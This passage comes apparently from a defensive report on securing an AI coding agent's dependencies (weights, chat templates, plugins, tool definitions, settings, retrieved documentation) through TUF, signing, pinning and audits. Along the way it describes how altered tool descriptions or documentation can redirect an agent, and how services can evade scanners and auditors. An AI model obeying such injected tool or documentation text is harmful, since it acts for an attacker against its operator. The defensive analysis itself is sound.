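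In the last attempt, the attacker serves the current timestamp and snapshot with plugin version 5, prompt file version 8 and tool manifest version 11. Plugin version 5 relies on the manifest to list the tools that need confirmation, but manifest 11 is too old to include that list. Each file is authentic, but together they would let Heron delete files without asking. Snapshot 40 lists manifest 12, so the client rejects manifest 11 in step 5. This check works even on a new computer that has never received manifest 12, which closes the gap that *Mercury* describes.

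A new computer is less protected against an attacker who replays a complete set of old metadata, because it has no earlier version numbers to compare. It can reject the old set only if the timestamp has expired, so a short timestamp lifetime helps, and the computer's clock must be correct.

All the checks would pass if the maker itself signed a harmful prompt file as version 9. Samuel and colleagues assume that the publisher's development process is secure and leave securing it to others.

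### How much several keys help

A role can have several keys and require a minimum number of signatures, called the threshold. If a role has one key and that key has a 5% chance of compromise, an attacker has a 5% chance of being able to sign for the role. If the role has three such keys and requires two signatures, the attacker needs any two of them or all three. The chance is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

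or 0.725%, about a seventh of the risk with one key. Having three keys makes things worse if any one of them is enough, because the attacker then has three targets and a 14.3% chance of getting at least one.

Publishers can also lose keys. Requiring both of two keys to sign lowers the chance of compromise to 0.25%, but if the publisher also has a 5% chance of losing each key, it has a 9.75% chance of losing at least one and being unable to sign. If any two of three keys are enough, the publisher can lose one and still sign. The chance of losing two or more is 0.725%, the same as the chance of compromise.

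The calculation assumes that the compromises are independent, so stealing one key doesn't make it easier to steal another. If all three keys are on the same laptop, an attacker has a 5% chance of getting them all, the same as for one key. In a milder case, each key still has a 5% chance of compromise, but this includes a 1% chance of a single break-in that exposes all three. An attacker then gets at least two of the three keys about 1.5% of the time, twice the figure for independent keys.

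Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with too many keys will probably store many of them together, where they are no safer than a single key. LiteLLM's two-engineer release rule had a similar weakness, because one stolen token led to both identities.

Separating the roles also limits what an attacker can do with each stolen key. This table summarises the researchers' analysis for an attacker who can answer download requests and has stolen enough keys to meet the threshold for the role listed. Their paper called the snapshot role "release".

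| Roles whose keys the attacker has | Can install harmful files? | Can withhold updates unnoticed? | Can mix old and new files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until other metadata expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root metadata expires | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root metadata expires | Yes |
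| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Stolen targets keys may be more dangerous in practice than the row for targets shows. If the publisher's server automatically signs a new snapshot and timestamp whenever somebody uploads targets metadata, a thief with the targets keys can upload a harmful file and the server will sign the other metadata for it. The researchers therefore recommend thresholds for root and targets, and consider one key enough for snapshot and timestamp.

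These protections also depend on software that applies the rules correctly. In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-fphv-w9fq-2525* (2026) reported that go-tuf, a Go implementation of TUF, accepted a threshold of zero for delegated roles. A compromised or badly configured repository could therefore turn off signature checking. Version 2.3.1 fixed the flaw, which NVD's *CVE-2026-23992* (2026) classifies as improper verification of a signature. *Update TUF threshold information and editor details* (Cappos and Pühringer, 2026) then reworded the specification to make clear that a threshold must be at least one.

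### What related systems add

TUF normally offers every client the same set of files. That doesn't suit carmakers, because two cars may contain different computers and need different software. In 2016, a group that included New York University and the University of Michigan started developing Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles. The Uptane standard uses two repositories. The image repository holds signed metadata for all the software the carmaker has approved, and the signing keys are ideally kept offline. The director repository keeps track of what each car has installed and signs instructions for that car with an online key.

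A car installs a file only if both repositories list it. Somebody who breaks into the director could choose a bad combination of approved files for one car, but could not add a file of their own. The Notepad++ attackers could do much more to the users they selected. Uptane's threat model ranges from reading an update to controlling the vehicle.

With Sigstore, a project doesn't have to protect a signing key for years. The project's release program proves its identity, for example as the release job of a specific GitHub repository. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links this identity to a new key. The program signs the file, records the signature in a public log and deletes the key. Users check which project signed the file, so they don't have to keep track of its keys.

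PyPI has accepted signed statements of this kind, called attestations, since November 2024. According to Sigstore's announcement, projects with the usual automated release setup produce them by default, and Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) reports that most such projects would not have to change anything. PyPI rejects attestations whose signatures it can't verify, but people who want to check them before installing a package have to fetch them separately (PyPI, 2024). PyPI's page for TUF's own Python toolkit shows that GitHub's release service signed version 7.0.1, that PyPI verified it on 2 September 2026, and that the transparency log has an entry for it (PyPI, 2026).

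The operator of a transparency log may add entries but not change or delete them. To let others check this, the operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one extra hash for each level, or about log₂ n hashes for n entries, which is about 20 for a million entries and 30 for a billion. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the final hash, so anyone who has kept an earlier final hash can detect it.

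A log makes it harder to sign a harmful file in secret, though it doesn't prevent the signing. If an updater refuses files that aren't in the log, an attacker with a stolen key has to record the harmful file publicly. A publisher who watches the log will notice an entry they didn't make. Watchers need to compare final hashes with each other, because a dishonest log operator could show them different logs. When an attacker uses the official release process, as in the second LiteLLM attack, the entry looks like any other release.

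The system in-toto records how a file was made. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, such as fetching the source code, testing it and building the program, and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A user can then check that the source code entering the build matches the code from the repository. A compromised build server could sign a false record of its own step, so in-toto doesn't replace a second build on a separate system. in-toto's *Adopters* lists SolarWinds and Datadog, which uses in-toto for add-ons to its monitoring software.

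SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a graded set of requirements for software builds. At build level 1, the publisher supplies a record of how it made the file. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the build steps. A buyer can ask for a certain level without studying a supplier's build system in detail. Even a level 3 record does not show whether the source code is safe.

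### Who uses them, and why TUF is hard to run

TUF is probably most successful where users never notice it. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its top-level keys, which Sigstore created in a live-streamed ceremony in June 2021, according to The Update Framework's *News*. VMware's *TUF Enhancing Software Update Security* (2020) reported that Amazon's Bottlerocket and Google's Fuchsia operating systems used TUF for updates. The Update Framework's *Timeline* says that Automotive Grade Linux, a shared operating system for cars, included an implementation of Uptane in 2018.

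A repository can use TUF without using all of its protections. In June 2026, the signing page of Thomson Reuters (2026) showed a working TUF repository that had expiry dates and separate roles but required only one signature for every role, including root, so its signature thresholds added no protection.

PyPI has struggled the longest to adopt TUF. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposed that PyPI sign TUF metadata for all its packages. The project paused in 2019 for lack of money and resumed when the Python Software Foundation found funding. The foundation held a key ceremony in October 2020. *It's happening* (EuroPython, July 2024), the announcement of a talk by people working on the project, acknowledged that the plan was still not in production. In February 2026 the proposal's official status was still "Accepted", a stage before "Final".

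The size of PyPI is one reason. In the 2010 trial, a snapshot of about 8,000 libraries was 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed, and it changed with every release. The later plan allows for changes as often as every minute. It divides the packages among many small metadata files so that a client doesn't have to download everything. VMware's *Implementing PEP 458 to Secure PyPI Downloads* (2022), one programmer's account, describes parsing more than 16,000 of these files and a first code contribution that was very large but still incomplete.

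PyPI's maintainers would also have had to review this code and look after it for years. de Araujo, Lock and Pühringer halved the code but concluded that the change was still too drastic. They began building a separate service instead, RSTUF, that PyPI and other registries could call when someone uploads a package.

The same simplification reduced the offline roles from two to one and used a single online key for all the others. This makes TUF easier to run, but anyone who stole that key could sign harmful packages until PyPI replaced it using its offline root key. Kuppusamy and colleagues had already accepted a similar risk. Their plan protects users from malicious mirrors and delivery networks, but they assumed that nobody would steal PyPI's online keys. A stronger proposal, PEP 480, would have developers sign their own packages.

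Attestations reached PyPI after about a year of work, partly because they sit beside the existing packages and nobody has to renew them every day. But they give users less assurance, because an attestation links a file to its publisher without showing that the file is the newest.

Docker, whose software packages programs into ready-to-run images, launched Docker Content Trust in 2015 using a TUF-based service called Notary. Users had to turn on the checks themselves. Docker (2025) reported that by July 2025, fewer than 0.05% of image downloads from its main registry used the system, and nobody was actively maintaining the original Notary code. Docker plans to shut the service down on 8 December 2026. Microsoft began phasing out the same feature in its own registry in March 2025 and will remove it in March 2028.

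Docker's documentation points users to Notation and Cosign, part of Sigstore, as replacements. Both sign individual images, but a signature alone doesn't show that an image is the latest. The low usage is better evidence against making security checks optional than against TUF's design, since most people never change a default setting.

New adopters still struggle with small details. Morphir's rules for converting metadata to bytes before signing differ slightly from those in TUF's reference software, so signatures from the standard tools may fail. One rule treated different encodings of the same accented letter as identical, so someone with the online keys could have changed the encoding of signed text without invalidating the targets signature. In November 2026 the maintainers decided that clients must reject any text that isn't already in the standard encoding.

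Short expiry dates also require frequent re-signing. If Morphir's automatic signing stopped for a long weekend, every client would find an expired timestamp, just as it would during a freeze attack. To limit the disruption, Morphir lets people keep using installed tools when metadata expires, but not choose new ones. If the client has a record that the publisher revoked a tool, that tool won't start, even when the computer is offline.

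## Signing and pinning an agent's dependencies

TUF suits files that a publisher releases in numbered versions. Heron's database skill could be released that way, but Heron's documentation service generates a new answer to every query, so there is no release to sign. For each dependency, an operator needs to know which bytes stay the same long enough to hash, who could sign them, and whether anyone does yet.

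| Dependency | What the operator can hash | Who could sign it | What existed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every file in the model's folder | The developer, or whoever made a compressed copy | OpenSSF Model Signing, for publishers who choose to use it |
| Chat template | The template's text | The developer | A proposal to list templates separately in CycloneDX |
| Plugins and skills | The package, or the commit it came from | The publisher, the marketplace or the operator's own company | Commit pins in some marketplaces, and signed publishing records on PyPI |
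| Tool definitions | The list that the server sends | The company that runs the server | Pinning in some security tools, and a prototype for signed definitions |
| Settings | The file that the program received | The maker of the agent's program | Whatever each maker provides |
| Retrieved text | Only text that has already arrived | The author or the service | Saved copies of manuals |

### Weights and chat templates

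The firm hashed Heron's weights after downloading them, so a matching hash in November shows only that the file hasn't changed since March. A signature from the model's developer would also show that the firm had received what the developer published.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool in April 2025. It works like this:

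1. The publisher runs the tool on the model's folder, which may contain dozens of weight files as well as a configuration file and a chat template. The tool hashes each file.
2. The tool puts the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, with their own key or through Sigstore, and distributes the signature with the model.
4. The user runs the tool on the downloaded folder. It hashes the files again and compares them with the signed manifest. If a file has changed or is missing, the check fails.

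One signature can cover the weights, the template and any program code in a model's folder. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way. But checking the signature is an extra step, and users who don't know about the signature won't take it.

Model signing is less useful for the compressed GGUF files that many people run at home. Compression changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The volunteer who made the compressed version can sign it, but that signature only identifies who made the file and doesn't show that it is a faithful copy of the original. The firm could instead download the signed original and compress it itself.

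Compressing a model doesn't have to change its chat template, so the template could keep the developer's signature even in a file compressed by a volunteer. CycloneDX, a standard format for bills of materials, which list the parts of a software product, can already include AI models. A proposal for CycloneDX would support signed templates by making the chat template a separate component that somebody can sign.

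Checking templates separately would be much less work than checking whole files, because on average hundreds of GGUF files share each distinct template. A signature would protect users only if the software that loads the model verified it. Verification would also fail for templates that volunteers had changed for good reasons, such as fixing a mistake, so somebody would have to review and re-sign those.

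### Plugins and skills

A marketplace can pin a plugin by listing the exact commit that its reviewers approved, but not every plugin is pinned. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that Claude Code plugin updates had no version pinning or content hash, so reinstalling a plugin fetched whatever the repository contained at that moment. It also pointed out that a skill can call a command, which runs a script, which contacts an MCP server, even though the user agreed only to the installation.

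Plugins are becoming more standardised, which should make them easier to hash and sign. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes an open standard, published on 6 August, for packaging skills and MCP servers into one plugin that works with several agents. Its backers include Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Google. One hash can cover everything in the package, but if the package contains only the address of a remote server, the hash doesn't cover what the server does.

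Package registries already provide some signed evidence of a package's origin. PyPI verified on 2 October 2026 that version 2.3.0 of the official Python toolkit for MCP came from its listed publisher, and it shows the file's hash and an entry in a transparency log. The official MCP registry offers less, and as of August it still did not require code to be signed, according to Real Python (2026).

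Some package managers also check whether a new release has weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones. pnpm, which manages JavaScript packages, has an optional rule that blocks such releases. This could stop an attacker who has stolen an upload token but can't use the project's normal release process. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) tested the rule on popular npm packages, and the rule blocked 1.6% of them, or 92 installations. Most of these failures came from a single security fix for an older version.

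The rule can also flag an attack only if earlier releases had stronger evidence, which was true of 17.5% of the attacked packages in the study. The number of incidents was small, so the plausible range is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%. Waiting a full day before installing a new release kept out most of the malicious releases that the researchers reconstructed, so a short wait is probably the better first step for most operators.

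A company can also keep its own copies of the plugins it has approved, so that a change in the original repository has no effect until someone at the company imports it. The software company JFrog sells a private repository for this purpose. According to JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings*, its program downloads, verifies and installs approved plugins for Cursor and Codex, and administrators can look up which machines received a particular version. JFrog listed scanning for known vulnerabilities as "coming soon", so customers still needed another way to learn when an approved plugin needed a fix.

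### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, AIR showed that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI had not been enforcing plugin pins properly, a flaw it named Plugin4Shell. Each agent requested the pinned commit but did not check that the installed code matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore have different code installed while the agent reported the approved commit.

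The marketplace's reviewers and a user who installed only reviewed plugins might all have done everything correctly. According to AIR, a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent on the user's computer turns the pin into installed files. The flaw was in the agent's program, so the choice of model made no difference.

The "millions" of affected agents in AIR's headline can only be an estimate of how many people used the four products. To attack any of those people, someone would also have needed control of the repository behind a plugin that person used.

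AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June, three months before publishing. Their responses differed:

| Agent | Vendor's response | Situation in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic released version 2.1.179 on 16 June and confirmed the fix to AIR the next day | Fixed, though the release notes did not mention it |
| Codex | OpenAI added a check in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | Fixed, with an entry in the public list of changes |
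| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Apparently still open |
| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not fix the program because it was retiring it | Open for anyone still using it |

None of the vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no number in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. Companies often use these numbers to find outdated software, so their usual scans might not have flagged an old version of Claude Code or Codex.

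AIR recommends that after fetching a plugin, the agent should check which commit it installed and stop if that differs from the pin. A pin protects the user only if the client checks the result. If an agent lacks this check, its operator can do a similar one by hashing the installed files and comparing them with a separate copy of the reviewed version.

Copilot's documentation had described pinned plugins as unaffected by later changes in their repositories, which shows why operators should test such promises. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that, since November, administrators have been able to require that Copilot's skills, MCP servers and other additions come only from plugins. This gives a company fewer sources to review, but it also makes testing more important, because a faulty plugin check can do more harm.

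### Pinning tool definitions

A tool definition has no commit ID, but the operator can still pin it without the server's help. The host would do the following:

1. When the user approves a tool, the host saves the server's address and the complete definition, including the description, input format and annotations. It also stores a hash of the definition.
2. Whenever the client fetches the tool list again, the host hashes each definition and compares it with the stored hash.
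3. If the hashes match, the host passes the definitions to the model without asking anyone.
4. If a definition has changed or a new tool has appeared, the host keeps that definition out of the model's context and shows the user the old and new text.
5. If the user approves the new definition, the host stores its hash. Otherwise the agent works without that tool.

The host must compare the tool definitions before the model reads them. In Invariant Labs' experiments, one tool's description changed how the agent used a different tool, so a check made only when the agent calls the changed tool could come too late.

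The host also needs to put each definition into a standard form before hashing it. The same definition may arrive with its fields in a different order, which would change the hash and cause a false alarm. The host has to keep the full text as well, because the hash alone can't show the user what changed.

When a new definition of Heron's bug-report tool includes the build log as an input, its hash no longer matches the one from March, and somebody at the firm can decide whether to allow the change before Heron sends any logs. Because the firm must approve each new version, the server's owner can no longer control Heron remotely by changing the definition.

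*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends this kind of check and compares it to how package managers pin the hashes of the packages they install and how phones ask for permission again when an updated app requests more access. It also recommends that clients identify a tool by its server as well as its name, so that another server can't take over the approval by offering a tool with the same name.

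Some security tools already pin definitions. Rostamzadeh and colleagues list pinning among the functions of Invariant Labs' scanner, MCP-Scan, but they describe it as a check that runs before the agent starts. An operator would need to repeat the scan whenever the definitions might have changed, while a check inside the host would run at every fetch.

For tools that run on the operator's own machine, the check can cover the code too. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a design that records hashes of a Python tool's code and dependencies when somebody registers the tool. Before processing the inputs to each call, the system recalculates the hashes and stops if they don't match. The firm couldn't do this with Heron's remote tool server, because it never receives the server's code.

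### The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface

A pin shows the firm that a definition has changed, but not whether the server's owner or an intruder changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) proposed an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), that adds this information. The provider signs each definition, including a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. Any change requires a new version and a new signature.

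The client already has the provider's public key, for example because it came with the host application. What the client does next depends on what it receives:

| What the client receives | What the client does |
|---|---|
| A definition with no valid signature | Hides the tool, warns the user or blocks it |
| A tool it has never seen | Asks the user to approve it |
| The approved version with the same hash | Accepts it without asking |
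| The approved version number with a different hash | Records possible tampering and asks again |
| A newer version | Asks again |
| An older version | Allows it, warns the user or blocks it, depending on the client's policy |

The last row is weaker than TUF, whose clients reject older metadata. Blocking the older version would be a safer default.

ETDI can also use OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access to online services. An identity provider issues a signed token that links a tool to a particular version and set of permissions, and can later withdraw the token. Clients no longer have to track many providers' keys, but they all depend on the identity provider. Bhatt and colleagues also suggest checking each call against rules that consider, for example, who the user is and which tools the agent has already called, which they expect to add some delay.

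An example in the ETDI paper shows the scheme's main gap. A user approves a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper. The provider later alters the server's code so that the tool also searches for and uploads financial documents, but leaves the tool's name and version number unchanged. If the rest of the definition also stays the same, the definition's hash and signature remain valid.

As a partial answer, ETDI includes in the definition a hash of the technical description of the tool's interface, so changing the interface requires a new version. But the provider supplies this hash, and the code behind the interface can change while the interface stays the same. The permissions might still stop the wallpaper tool from reading documents if the operating system or the host enforces them.

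Bhatt and colleagues published a prototype and argued for its security, but did not measure how many attacks it stopped or how much delay it added. A Python version is available, and according to *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security* on PyPI, existing MCP servers work with it unchanged. Gaire and colleagues included ETDI in their December 2025 survey of emerging defences. There appears to be no independent evaluation of ETDI and no public sign that a major agent has adopted it.

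Signing is hard to get adopted because providers and clients each have little reason to go first. A client that blocked every unsigned tool today would have almost nothing to offer its users, and one that accepted them with a warning would show that warning constantly. Bhatt and colleagues list adoption among the main challenges, along with managing keys and designing approval requests that people can understand. Pinning avoids most of these problems because an operator can use it without any provider taking part, so it is the more practical choice for now.

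### Settings and retrieved text

The maker of Heron's program could sign the settings file with a key it keeps off the settings server. An intruder on that server could then no longer forge new settings, but could still replay old ones unless the signed file also had a version number and an expiry date.

The signature wouldn't protect the firm from the maker, which could turn off Heron's confirmation step in the settings file and sign the changed file. To prevent that, the firm would have to pin the file and compare each new version with the pinned one before Heron uses it. This works only if Heron's program allows pinning, and it delays urgent changes, such as one that disables a compromised plugin.

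Signing documentation is harder because retrieval services usually return short passages. If a library's maintainers signed each page of their manual, Heron's program could check that the documentation service hadn't altered a full page, but it couldn't check an extract on its own. The maintainers would have to sign each passage, or the service would have to supply the full page along with it.

Even with valid signatures, nobody at the firm would have read the text before Heron did. The firm can decide in advance whose pages Heron may use, but it can't approve a page that doesn't exist yet. In the ContextCrush test, the harmful rules came from a library's registered owner, who could have signed them. A signature would still help after an incident by showing whose key had signed the text that Heron read.

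The firm could keep saved manuals for the few libraries that handle payments or passwords, and let Heron use live documentation for everything else.

### Signed tools that leak data

A signature shows where a file came from, but its publisher may still be malicious or careless. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested a properly signed MCP tool that did its advertised job while leaking private data to a service it was allowed to contact. They ran it under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files and network addresses a tool can use. The defence blocked an attempt to send data to an unlisted address but missed the leak to the permitted service in every trial.

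The researchers then generated 91 variants of harmful tools. A list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 variants (78%) that sent data to an attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted address.

The researchers' own defence starts temporary copies of the tool for each call and gives each copy only the data that its destination is allowed to receive. A harmful tool still runs, but it has no other data to leak. The researchers detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, while the other defences and a reduced version of their own allowed it in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which would hardly be noticeable next to the time a model takes to write its answer.

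This protection depends on the operator labelling data correctly and on the copies being properly isolated. It doesn't stop a tool from sending a harmful command, such as an order to delete records, to a permitted service. It also requires the operator to run the tool's code, so it would work for a local tool server but not for Heron's remote one. The firm can limit what it sends to a remote server, but the server's owner controls what happens to the data after that.

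### Fixes that arrive late

Pinning keeps out good changes along with bad ones. Suppose a firm had pinned Claude Code itself to the version before 2.1.179 and read the release notes before each update. The notes for 2.1.179 mentioned connection problems, scrolling and plugin loading speed, so the firm might have decided to wait. It would then have kept the Plugin4Shell flaw, and it could not have learned from public sources why the update mattered until AIR published its findings three months later.

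Anthropic may have had a good reason to keep quiet, since an announcement in June could have helped attackers find the same flaw in the three other agents before their vendors fixed it. But its silence means that an operator can't rely on release notes to identify every security fix.

A pin therefore works best if the firm reviews it on a regular schedule. The firm could check ordinary plugins once a month and install security fixes the day they are announced, after comparing the new version with the old one. It should probably update the agent's own program more often than a skill that is only a few pages of text, because a flaw in the program can affect every plugin.

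### When approval becomes a habit

Users can come to approve changed definitions as routinely as they approve tool calls. Shen and colleagues list this consent fatigue among their MCP threats. Suppose Heron used eight tool servers with 25 tools each, and each server's monthly release changed about half its definitions. A host that asked about each tool separately would make about 100 requests a month. Asking once per release would reduce this to eight, though each request would take longer to read.

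Hosts could also highlight changes that give a tool more data or wider permissions. Approving the remaining changes automatically would be risky, because one new sentence in a description can change what the model does. Plugin managers can instead request approval too rarely. GitHub documents a Copilot option that updates all installed plugins with one command, which is convenient but encourages people to accept many changes at once.

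A larger company could have one person review changes for everyone. That person would compare the new definitions, skills and templates with the old ones, then sign a list of the approved hashes with the company's key. Each copy of the agent would accept only files and definitions whose hashes are on that list. Other employees would not be asked to approve these changes, and the signature would record the company's decision as well as the publisher's.

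## Auditing an agent for changes after release

A signed list of approved hashes covers the files and tool definitions that an agent loads, but not the responses of a live service or a dependency left off the list. An audit can find changes in these too, by comparing what the agent receives and does now with an earlier record.

| Step | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every dependency | Channels that nobody had noticed | Dependencies that load only in unusual jobs |
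| 2. Record every network request during normal tasks | Services missing from the list | What a remote server does after it receives a request |
| 3. Save the exact text and files received | The wording that came before a particular action | Anything that arrived before the recording began |
| 4. Lock versions | Files that differ from the approved ones | Harm already in the approved version, and changes at live services |
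| 5. Repeat the same tasks later | Changes in what the agent does | Changes that affect only other tasks |
| 6. Compare the two records | Changed inputs, even if the agent ignored them | Answers that a service gave only to other customers |
| 7. Trace each difference to its source | The dependency that caused it | The supplier's reasons for the change |

### Making the first record

The firm can start its list of dependencies from Heron's configuration files and package manager. For each one, the firm notes who can change it, when Heron fetches it and which version somebody last approved. The list also has to include whatever those dependencies load. FutureSearch, for example, received a harmful version of LiteLLM because an MCP plugin depended on the package.

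Network records show what the list left out. The firm can send all of Heron's connections through a proxy, a program that forwards requests and records them. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a set of recommendations from the US National Security Agency, advises using a proxy that also restricts which outside addresses the agent can reach. Because most connections are encrypted, a simple proxy records only the address and the amount of data. To see the contents, the firm has to let the proxy decrypt the traffic, which prevents some programs from connecting.

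The contents of an agent's requests can matter more than where they are sent. The harmful version of postmark-mcp added a recipient to every email. Saved requests would have shown the extra recipient, but a list of servers contacted would probably have shown only the usual email service.

The recording should last at least a week and include a restart, to catch anything that Heron downloads at startup or overnight. Even then, it will miss traffic that doesn't pass through the firm's proxy, such as a bug report that Heron's tool server passes on to another company. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from allied countries, warns that tools may act outside the part of the system that the operator monitors.

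The firm should save text when it arrives from the network and again in the form the model reads, after the chat template has formatted it. Comparing the two copies shows what the template and the agent's program added. The NSA recommends logging the exact inputs to each tool call and, where feasible, a hash of the result. A hash takes up little space and shows whether two results match, but the firm needs the full text to see what changed.

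The Australian guidance also warns that agents' logs can become very large and repetitive. A small firm can probably store them. Suppose a job takes 30 model calls, and the text the model reads grows steadily to 200 kilobytes by the last one. Saving all of that text at every call takes about 3 megabytes per job, or 45 megabytes a day for 15 jobs. Saving only the new text would take about 3 megabytes a day.

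Privacy is a bigger concern than storage, because the records contain any passwords and customer data that Heron has read. The firm therefore has to restrict who can open them. The guidance also recommends giving agents no write access to their logs, which would keep a hijacked agent from erasing the evidence.

Locking versions leaves fewer things that can differ at the next audit. The firm should lock the agent's own program, the inference engine, plugins and skills, because an update to any of them can change what Heron does.

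### Running the agent disconnected

Next, the firm can run the same tasks on a test machine with all outside connections blocked. The weights, the saved chat template and the installed skills still work, so anything Heron can still do depends only on that machine. Tasks that fail or turn out differently depend on something outside it.

This test may also show where a safeguard comes from. If Heron loses access to the settings server and stops asking before it deletes files, the confirmation rule was probably one of the maker's remote settings, not a built-in default.

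Disconnecting everything changes a lot at once, though, and Heron may behave oddly because it is reacting to error messages. A more precise test uses a local program that returns the answers saved in March, so Heron can work as if the outside services had not changed since then. The test stops working when Heron sends a request that isn't in the record, which may happen early in a job because the model words its searches differently each time.

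The firm can avoid that problem by replaying one step at a time. It gives the model the exact text saved at step 12 of a March job and looks at what the model does next. It then gives the model the saved text for step 13, whatever the model did at step 12. The weights and the input are the same as in March, so a consistent difference points to the inference engine or its settings. A customer of a hosted model can't interpret this test as easily, because the provider may have changed the model since March.

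### Repeating the tasks and comparing

For the later runs, the firm might choose 20 tasks that together use all of Heron's tools. It keeps a copy of its code from March, so that Heron always starts with the same code. The copy can include fake passwords and fake customer records. If one of these appears in an outgoing request, the firm knows that something is wrong without comparing runs.

The firm should repeat the tasks after every approved update and at irregular times in between. A fixed schedule could miss a change that takes effect only at certain hours, as the altered Polyfill code did.

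Heron will not do the same thing each time even if nothing has changed. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives three reasons why identical prompts can lead to different actions: randomness in the model, differences in the context window and changing inputs from the agent's surroundings. It therefore makes sense to compare Heron's inputs before comparing its actions, because two copies of an input such as a tool definition can be checked for an exact match.

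Comparing behaviour requires several runs of each task. Suppose Heron ran the project's software tests in all 20 runs of one task in March, but skipped them in 3 of 20 runs in November. If nothing had changed, those three skips could have fallen anywhere among the 40 runs. The chance that all three would fall in November is

(20 × 19 × 18) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 11.5%.

That is weak evidence of a change. With five skips instead of three, the chance would be 2.4%, which deserves a closer look. But if the firm compares 20 unrelated behaviours and investigates every result with a chance below 5%, it should expect up to one false alarm per audit.

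### Tracing a difference to its source

Suppose Heron starts attaching build logs to its bug reports in November. The firm checks its records and finds that the tool definition, the database skill, the settings file and two documentation pages have changed since March. It reruns the job several times with the saved November inputs, restoring one March version at a time. If Heron stops attaching the logs when the firm restores the old tool definition, the new definition was at least part of the cause.

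When there are many changes, it is quicker to reverse half of them at once, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on. Sixteen changes would take four rounds instead of up to sixteen. This works only if a single change is responsible. If either of two changes is enough to cause the behaviour, reversing only one makes no difference. In that case, the firm can start from the complete March set and add the new versions one by one.

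Once the firm knows which dependency is responsible, it can try to find out who changed it. A skill's repository records an author for each commit, although an attacker may have used a stolen account. A remote service may publish no history, so the firm's saved copies could be the only evidence of what the service used to send.

### Why an early scan cannot vouch for later content

A scanner examines one version of a file at one moment. Its result applies to a file an agent loads later only if that file has the same hash as the scanned version. Even then, the result doesn't cover anything the file links to, as AIR showed by changing a linked page after its skill had passed. A marketplace that displays a "passed" badge should therefore also show the date of the scan and the hash of the scanned version.

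In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, Judson and Hess (2026) reported that skill scanners were unreliable in Trail of Bits' tests. Scanners have particular difficulty with written instructions, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that those built to find bad code and malware often can't detect prompt injection.

Scans are still an easy way to catch known malware before installation. Repeating them can be worthwhile even if the files haven't changed, because scanners are updated to recognise new threats. The Hacker News advises companies to get all new skills from a single source they control and to recheck each skill after any change.

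Some tools also watch an agent while it works. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that MCP-Scan can monitor the traffic between an agent and its servers as well as scan configuration files. If a tool definition changes after a scan, monitoring can catch the change when it arrives. But a monitor that looks for harmful text instead of comparing versions still has to recognise the text as harmful.

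### When auditors and users get different answers

A service may send an auditor different content from what it sends its users, either for ordinary business reasons or because an attacker has targeted certain users, as in the Notepad++ case. The discussion so far assumes that the content is the same.

The timing of a check can also matter. The NSA notes that in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server changed its instruction only after its second use. An auditor who connected once would have missed the change.

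Repeated checks work well if a service alters its answers at random. Suppose Heron's documentation service returns altered content for 1% of requests. Each check has a 99% chance of missing it, so the chance that 300 independent checks all miss it is

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%.

If the service alters a small share of its answers, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection is roughly three divided by that share. If it altered one answer in a thousand, the firm would need about 3,000 checks.

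These figures assume the checks are independent. If a gateway stores each answer for five minutes, 300 identical requests in one minute all return the same stored copy and count as a single check. Sending them five minutes apart to avoid this would take about 25 hours. The figures also assume the firm recognises every altered answer it receives. If it recognises only half, it will miss the problem in 300 checks about 22% of the time.

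If the service alters content only for chosen customers and the auditor isn't one of them, the auditor will never see the altered content, no matter how many checks they run. The evidence exists only in the records of the customers who received that content.

The same calculation applies to customers instead of requests. If a large service targeted 1% of its customers at random, comparing the records of 300 randomly selected customers would miss every target about 4.9% of the time. If it targeted only one customer, the comparison would have to include that customer to find the target. The Notepad++ attackers chose so few targets that a random sample of 300 users would almost certainly have included none of them.

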